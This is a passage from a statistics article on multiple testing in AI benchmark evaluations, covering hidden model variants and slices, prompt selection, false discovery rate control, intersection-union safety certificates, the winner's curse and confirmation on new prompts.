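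- The lead of the top-ranked model was 2.61 standard errors. It could survive 17 hidden variants if ρ_w was at least 0.56, but only 8 after a further allowance for quantities estimated from the selected model.
- The second claim, at 3.26 standard errors, passed a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. The correlation method didn't apply at ρ_w = 0.56, because the model and its rival were too similar.
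- The third, at 1.81 standard errors, failed with as few as three variants.

The audit doesn't show that any of these developers tested variants in private. The other 391 leads may be real, but the benchmark had too few questions to confirm them.

### From hidden models to hidden slices

This method would need several changes before a reader could apply it to slices. All the variants of a model answer the same questions, and the method measures each variant's lead over the same rival score. Separate slices contain different items, so the rival's score also varies between them. The correlation between two slices' gaps then comes from the items the slices share, as in the overlap formula, and is usually close to zero when they share none.

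In that case the calculation reduces to Šidák's formula. A gap with a local p-value of p stays significant at the 5% level if the search covered at most ln(0.95)/ln(1 − p) slices. For the Korean fraud cell from the original example, which has a p-value of 0.0074, the limit is 6 slices. It would be 51 for a p-value of 0.001 and 512 for 0.0001. The limit could be higher if the slices overlap.

Defining another slice takes a line of code, which is less work than training another model variant. If each item has ten yes-or-no tags, and a slice can require, exclude or ignore each tag, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible slices, although some may be empty. A reader who suspects such a search would need to see a gap of about 4.9 standard errors to call it significant under a Bonferroni correction.

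The method also requires the developer to fix the set of variants before seeing benchmark results. A slice invented after reading the failures breaks this rule, unless the family includes every slice the evaluator could have invented. This is possible with ten tags, because their 59,048 combinations form a fixed list.

Unreported slices can be easier to check than the losing variants of a private model, which leave no public record of their results. If the evaluator publishes the result and tags for every item, a reader can calculate the gap on any slice and its correlation with the gap on any other, including slices that the evaluator never mentioned.

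### Choosing the prompt after the scores are in

The choice of prompt can also be hidden. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Users can give these models a short instruction describing the task, and the leaderboard's software lets developers choose their own. For each of 11 tasks, the study generated about 40 reasonable prompts and compared their scores with the published score.

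Most of the models had published scores above the median for these prompts. When one model used its best prompt for each task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. If the others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, even the one that normally came last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe this as an upper limit, since no developer controls a rival's prompts on a public leaderboard.

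These results show how much room developers had to select favourable scores, but not that they did so. A model may do better with the published prompt because its developers trained it with similar wording. Some published scores were also unusually low, which is hard to explain by favourable selection.

A trials factor solves only part of this problem. The best of 40 prompts scores higher partly by chance, but some prompts also work better. Comparing one model's best prompt with another's default prompt is unfair even if the gap is highly significant. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing several prompts and reporting the spread of scores.

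### What recent evaluations correct for

Some researchers now correct across large families of tests. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) altered language models' internal activity to make them use more metaphors, idioms, irony or sarcasm. They tested this change in 408 combinations of model, language pair and figure of speech, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 408 at once. The change significantly increased the intended figure of speech in 233 combinations and significantly reduced it in 6. At a 5% false discovery rate, up to about 12 of these 239 findings could be false on average. All six reductions could be among them, because the limit applies to the whole list rather than to each part.

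The same paper treats 88 other comparisons as four families of 22, one for each model. With Bonferroni, this split would raise the significance threshold fourfold. The split usually matters less with Benjamini-Hochberg, whose threshold depends on the share of results that are significant.

*MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for adapting a language model to many languages. In the main experiments, the researchers compare all 28 pairs of eight systems and apply Holm's procedure separately for each combination of four benchmarks and two training set-ups. They clearly state that this gives eight families of tests, but each family has its own 5% limit, so the chance of at least one false finding across all eight could be as high as 40%. They label two earlier stages exploratory because they used the same results to choose configurations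 and to compare them. This caution was sensible, since the top configuration from the earlier search was never the best in the larger experiments.

A correction can cover thousands of comparisons and still miss the main source of error. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages. It divided 4,992 comparisons into four groups and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each group. Only 27 comparisons lost significance, possibly because many gaps were large, especially for languages such as Wolof and Yoruba. If 80% of the results in a group are significant after correction, the threshold is 0.04, so only results with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 lose significance.

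The p-values themselves are a bigger concern. The researchers ran every test five times on the same questions and used t-tests on the paired runs. The t-tests measure how much a score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with different questions, and correcting for 4,992 comparisons doesn't account for that second source of error. For example, one model's average score on 187 questions in French rose from 54.7% to 56.9% after extra training. A t-test on the five published pairs of scores gives a p-value of about 0.005. But if the training changed the result on a quarter of the questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of 3.7 points, more than the 2.2-point gain.

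Evaluators can also shrink the family by leaving out slices. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) translated problems from a children's mathematics competition into 108 languages and tested models in 16 of them. They compared the models' accuracy in only 12, which they judged could be "fairly compared". For this comparison, they report average accuracy and its correlation with each language's presence on the internet, and mention no correction for the number of languages tested.

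The rule used to drop the four languages determines whether their exclusion is a problem. Each language's set included only the problems that passed a check of translation quality, so the sets differed. Excluding a language because too few problems passed would not bias the comparison of scores, but excluding it because the models' accuracy looked unusual would add another search over the results. If all 16 languages were suitable and an evaluator dropped any that failed an independent test at the 5% level, at least one would be dropped 56% of the time. Publishing all 16 results and marking the doubtful four would let readers decide whether to exclude them.

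### Preregistration and full publication

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. For an evaluation, the plan would list the slices, prompts, exclusion rules, family of tests and correction for multiple comparisons. Preregistration works well when the data don't yet exist, but an evaluator can run a public model on a public benchmark in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a plan that fits them.

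Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop a method on current models, register it with precise rules for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't adjust the prompts to suit that model because it doesn't exist when they register the method.

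They tried this on two tasks in which a language model labels data and the true effect is zero. In one, models decided whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, although the second day was no lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false effect in one model failed to produce it in the next. In a preregistered test on a new model, 6 of 7 set-ups failed to reproduce the false effect.

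That success rate is less impressive than it sounds. In the calorie task, a false effect meant choosing the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. If the next model guessed at random, it would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false effects would disappear anyway. The protocol removes most of the advantage gained by tuning, but the final test still needs a strict threshold.

For benchmark slices, testing a new model under the protocol can show whether weakness on Korean fraud requests is common among models, but not whether model B has it. The results could also still reflect oddities in the prompts. If the 50 Korean requests happen to include several confusing translations, the new model will face the same ones. Testing a claim about model B requires new prompts, which the evaluator can write after registering the slice.

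Publishing every cell takes less effort and can be done for evaluations that are already finished. A table of 120 gaps with their discordant pairs lets readers choose a family of tests and apply Holm's procedure themselves. Publishing item-level results, which for the example grid are 12,000 passes and fails, is better because it also lets readers repeat the search with swapped labels. The evaluator can identify harmful prompts by number and keep the text private, as long as the file shows which answers belong to translations of the same prompt.

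Even a complete table doesn't show abandoned prompts, earlier versions of the benchmark or models that the developer never released. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tested and for a record showing that they fixed the set of candidates before seeing benchmark results. They point out that the declared number proves little without such a record. Publishing every result also lets readers run new searches. A reader who looks through 120 published cells and quotes the worst one has to correct for all 120, even if the evaluator singled out none of them.

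## Which correction fits which claim

The right correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, because each kind of claim can go wrong in its own way.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Error to control | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap exists somewhere | No slice has a gap | Reporting a gap when there are none | Global p-value |
| These particular slices have gaps | A named slice has no gap | Naming even one slice wrongly | Holm, or step-down label swapping |
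| These slices deserve follow-up | A listed slice has no gap | Too large a share of false leads | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| No slice has a gap above the tolerance | At least one slice has a gap above the tolerance | Certifying a model that has such a slice | Intersection-union test |

### A gap somewhere, or gaps in named slices

For the first claim, the overall gap can be better evidence than the most extreme slice. Suppose model B is 2 points less safe than model A in all 120 cells, each cell has 50 separately written prompts, and the two models' results differ on 20% of the prompts. The standard error is 6.3 points in one cell but only 0.58 points for all 6,000 prompts together. The overall gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, although probably no single cell would be significant after a correction. An evaluator who expects a similar gap everywhere should plan a single test of the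 overall gap, which needs no correction for the number of cells. Grosso and colleagues describe the same choice in physics. If a theory specifies how often a particle decays in each way, physicists fit all the decay channels together with one signal strength.

The second claim names slices, and Holm's procedure limits the chance that even one of them is named wrongly. Some methodologists think this correction is unnecessary. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need a correction when several tests give them several chances to reject one joint hypothesis, such as "no slice has a gap". If they test each hypothesis once and draw a separate conclusion about each, the error rate of each conclusion stays at 5%.

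A reader who had already chosen a slice, such as a Korean bank that looks up only the Korean fraud cell, can use that cell's local p-value. An evaluator who tests 120 cells and then reports the significant ones can't rely on local p-values alone. Each test still has a 5% error rate, but if there are no real gaps, every gap the evaluator reports will be a false positive.

### Lists for follow-up

An evaluator choosing which slices to investigate further can accept a few false leads. The relevant error is then the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. If there are no findings, the share counts as zero. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below 5% as follows:

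1. Sort the K local p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05/K, the second with 2 × 0.05/K, the third with 3 × 0.05/K, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and report that slice and all the slices before it.

In the earlier example with five harm categories, the p-values were 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports all five, while Holm's reported three. A slice can miss its own threshold and still be reported if a slice with a larger p-value passes. If the last two p-values had been 0.045 and 0.048, the fourth would have been above 0.04, but the procedure would still have reported it because the fifth was below 0.05.

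If the evaluator reports every slice with a p-value of at most t, chance produces at most Kt false findings on average. When the procedure reports k slices, t is k × 0.05/K, so Kt is 5% of k. The full proof is harder because k depends on the data, and it requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Comparing each slice with the overall average creates small negative correlations, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.4 when K is 120.

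Adding obvious findings can also put a doubtful one on the list. Suppose the smallest p-value among 120 cells is 0.004, well above its threshold of 0.0004. If the evaluator adds 20 cells in which everyone already knows that B is much worse, the doubtful cell moves to rank 21 of 140 and its threshold rises to 0.0075. The cell is now listed as a finding, although the evidence about it hasn't changed.

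Grosso and colleagues compared the procedures in a simulated search through 50 classes of collisions. Ten classes contained a real signal, with an expected local significance between 2.5 and 4.5 sigma, and 40 contained only background. After correcting for the mass scan within each class, they applied each rule across the classes at the 5% level. These are the averages over 3,000 simulated experiments:

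| Rule | Real signals found, out of 10 | False findings per experiment | Chance of any false finding | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction across classes | 7.0 | About 2 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.9 | 0.26 | 22% | 4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | About 0.04 | 4% | 1% |

Benjamini-Hochberg found over 40% more real signals than Bonferroni, and the relative gain was largest for weak signals. It found the weakest signal 15% of the time, compared with 7% for Bonferroni. The advantage depends on having many real signals. It was smaller in the earlier simulation of a particle with six decay channels, where Benjamini-Hochberg found 82% of the signals and Bonferroni found 74%.

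### The cost of a missed gap

Even Benjamini-Hochberg missed half of the real signals in the 50-class search. With no correction across classes, the list would have had about two more real signals than the Benjamini-Hochberg list and fewer than two more false ones, so it is the better choice if missing a real signal is at least as bad as following up a false one. Bonferroni is the best of the three only if a false signal is about seven times as bad as a missed one.

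These figures depend on how many gaps are real. If only one of the 50 classes had a real gap, the uncorrected list would contain an average of about 2.5 false findings and 0.7 real ones.

In an internal safety check, a false lead may waste a day of writing and grading new prompts. Missing a weakness on weapons requests could do far more harm, usually to people outside the company, so a lenient list makes sense. A public accusation should rest on stronger evidence because, as Tang and colleagues point out, falsely declaring a fairness violation can have regulatory and organisational consequences.

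Grosso and colleagues suggest using both standards in turn. Physicists would flag anomalies in a broad search at three sigma after correction, publish them as leads, and claim a discovery only after a separate analysis of fresh data reaches five sigma. The first threshold mainly determines how much follow-up work there is. An evaluator could likewise use Benjamini-Hochberg, or no correction, to choose which cells to test with new prompts, and then use Holm's procedure to decide which gaps to announce.

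### Showing that every slice is safe

Finding no significant gaps doesn't show that B is as safe as A in every cell. If a cell of 50 prompts has ten discordant pairs and all ten favour A, the gap is 20 points, but its p-value of 0.002 is above the Bonferroni threshold for 120 cells. Correcting for a larger search makes even fewer gaps significant, so a developer who wants a table without warnings benefits from the strictest correction available.

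To support a claim of safety, the evaluator has to reverse the null hypothesis. The new null is that B is less safe than A by at least the tolerance in one or more cells. The evaluator tests each cell at the 5% level for evidence that its gap is below the tolerance, and certifies B only if every cell passes. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

A claim that the gap is below the tolerance in every cell needs no correction for the number of cells, provided each cell must pass its own test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one cell has a gap at or above the tolerance, and that cell passes its test at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other cells to pass too cannot raise the chance of a false claim, so that chance is at most 5% for any number of cells and any dependence between them.

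Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed the intersection-union test for buyers of manufactured goods. One example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The intersection-union test doesn't need a realistic joint model of the results, which would be very difficult to build because some of the fabric tests measure a quantity, others count passes, and the results are probably correlated. Berger also proves that, under mild conditions, the buyer's risk of accepting bad fabric can reach the full 5%. The worst case is a fabric that only just fails one standard and easily meets all the others.

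*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which covers planning for experiments with several outcomes, points out that the test is often stricter than 5%. If two independent cells both have gaps exactly at the tolerance, the chance that both pass is 0.25%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may raise the level of each test to make up for its low power. That would be a mistake for a safety certificate, because if the evaluator tested each cell at 20%, a model with one cell at the tolerance and no other weakness could get a certificate one time in five.

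The price of skipping the correction is a large number of prompts. If 20% of pairs are discordant, the standard error with n prompts is √(0.20/n). To rule out a 5-point gap when the observed gap is exactly zero, the evaluator needs

1.645 × √(0.20/n) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 217. But even if the models are equally safe, the observed gap will be above zero about half the time, and the cell will then fail. For a 90% chance that all 120 independent cells pass, each needs about 1,820 prompts. If B is really 2 points less safe everywhere, which is within the tolerance, each cell needs about 5,060.

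An evaluator with fewer prompts can report an upper limit on the worst gap instead of a verdict. The largest of the 120 one-sided 95% upper limits is a valid choice, for the same reason that the intersection-union test is valid. With only 50 prompts per cell, this limit would typically be about 26 points even if the models were equally safe.

### Why physicists don't correct exclusions

Physicists correct for the number of masses they searched when they claim a discovery, but not when they claim that a particle does not exist at certain masses. For exclusions, they test each mass separately, usually at the 5% level, and rule out every mass that fails. An evaluator might hope to certify slices one at a time in the same way.

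*Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing* (Lockhart, 2010) explains why the physicists' method works. The null hypothesis at each mass is that the particle exists there, with the strength that theory predicts. A particle has only one mass, so at most one of these hypotheses is true, and at most one exclusion can be a mistake. The chance of that mistake is 5%, even if the physicists test infinitely many masses.

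More generally, if at most k of the null hypotheses can be true together, the trials factor is at most k. Lockhart gives the example of supersymmetry, which predicts five Higgs particles, so physicists could make up to five false exclusions. To keep the overall risk at the two-sigma level of 2.3%, they would need 2.6 sigma at each mass, however many masses they tested.

For slice-by-slice safety certificates, k is the number of slices, because a model can be weak in Korean, Swahili and Hindi at once and no theory limits how many weaknesses it has. If all 120 cells had gaps exactly at the tolerance, testing each at 5% would wrongly certify six of them on average, so the evaluator has to apply Holm's procedure to the tolerance tests. With no observed gap in any cell, each cell would then need about 890 prompts instead of 217. The intersection-union test avoids this correction only because it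 gives one certificate for the whole grid and requires every cell to pass, so a cell that passes by luck does no harm if another cell fails.

Combining certificates from different evaluators can cause the same problem. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) warns physicists against overlaying several exclusion plots and treating as excluded everything that any one experiment excluded. If three evaluators independently test a cell whose gap is exactly at the tolerance, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them certifies it.

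The consequences of a mistake also differ between particle physics and AI evaluation. Grosso and colleagues argue that the lenient 5% standard for exclusions is acceptable because a later experiment can still find a particle that an earlier one wrongly excluded. But wrongly certifying a model as safe may lead a company to release it, and the model could harm users before anyone repeats the test.

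### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Choosing a slice for its large gap also inflates the estimate of that gap. Suppose two models are equally safe in 120 independent cells, and each measured gap has a standard error of 6.3 points, as it would with 50 prompts per cell and 20% discordant pairs. The largest gap in A's favour will average about 16 points, although the true gap is zero. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around it will contain zero only about 5% of the time.

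A strict significance threshold doesn't prevent overstated gaps. In a cell of 50 prompts, a gap must be at least 26 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 120 cells. If the real gap is 10 points, any measured gap that passes will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.6.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews selective inference, a set of methods for dealing with it. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 90% intervals for the highest-scoring candidate contained its true value less than 1% of the time when all candidates were equal, 78% of the time when differences were moderate, and 89% when they were large. The curse is mild when one candidate is clearly the best, because chance then has little influence on which one wins.

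Wider intervals that cover every slice at once, such as Bonferroni's or the bootstrap margins of Cherian and Candès, also cover whichever slice the evaluator picks, but that guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate that was truly four standard errors better than the rest. Bonferroni's 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. They prefer intervals that are reliable for each possible winner, because people act on the winner they got. They accept that others may choose the average guarantee, since the stronger one sometimes leaves almost no power.

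One way to get the stronger guarantee is the conditional method, which calculates the interval as if results below the runner-up had been impossible. For example, if the largest gap is 25 points and the second largest is 16, the winner had to exceed 16 to be chosen. The interval then includes the real gaps that would make 25 an ordinary result among results above 16. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 37 points, compared with 13 to 37 for the ordinary interval.

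If the runner-up is at 24 points, the method no longer gives a useful interval. The lower end falls below −100 points, which is impossible for a gap between two pass rates. The winner barely won, so choosing it used nearly all the information in the result, leaving little to estimate the gap. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals have infinite average width.

### Splitting the data

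A simpler method is to choose slices using one part of the data and estimate their gaps using the rest. The evaluator can randomly assign 25 of the 50 prompts in each category to each part, keeping all translations of a prompt together. The evaluator can then choose slices in any way, including inventing a new one after reading the failures in the first part, because the second part plays no role in the choice. However, the split raises the standard error in each part from 6.3 to 8.9 points.

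A reader who has only a published table of gaps can't split the prompts, but can use a technique called data thinning. For each gap, the reader draws random noise from a bell curve with half the gap's standard error, and calculates

selection part = gap/2 + noise,
estimation part = gap/2 − noise.

If the gap follows a bell curve with a known standard error, these two parts are independent. The reader chooses the cell with the largest selection part and doubles its estimation part to estimate the gap. The standard error of this estimate is again 8.9 points. If the cells are correlated, the noise needs the same correlations. The reader should draw the noise only once, because redrawing it until an interesting cell is selected would be another search.

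Neufeld and colleagues tested these methods on regions found by a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly divides data by their properties, much as slice-finding software does. When there were no real differences between regions, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time. In a comparison with 200 observations and 20 properties, splitting, thinning and conditional intervals all reached the intended 90%. Splitting sometimes failed to give a useful interval because a region contained none of the held-out observations. The best-performing method added some randomness to the tree and then used all the data for the interval. It gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning for regions of similar quality, but statisticians have to derive it separately for each way of choosing regions.

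### Confirmation on new items

An evaluator can avoid losing data to a split by writing new prompts for the flagged slices. Suppose an evaluator flags six cells using the full grid of 120 cells, with 50 prompts in each, then writes 200 new prompts for each flagged cell. That takes 1,200 new prompts, while adding 150 to every cell would take 18,000. The new test has to correct for only six cells, so Holm's first threshold is 0.0083 instead of 0.00042. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* makes the same point about physics, where repeating a search at one specified mass involves little or no look-elsewhere effect.

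The evaluator should preregister the slices and the analysis, then estimate each gap from the new prompts alone. Pooling the new prompts with the old ones would bring back part of the exaggeration. If the real gap is zero, pooling 50 old prompts that showed a 16-point gap with 50 new ones gives an estimated gap of about 8 points.

The new test also needs enough prompts to detect a gap smaller than the one first flagged. Suppose the flagged gap was 16 points. For a single test at the 5% level, about 61 new prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. If the real gap is 8 points, the same test would detect it only about 29% of the time, and an 80% chance would require about 245 prompts. An evaluator who found no significant gap with 61 prompts would therefore have little reason to declare the slice safe.
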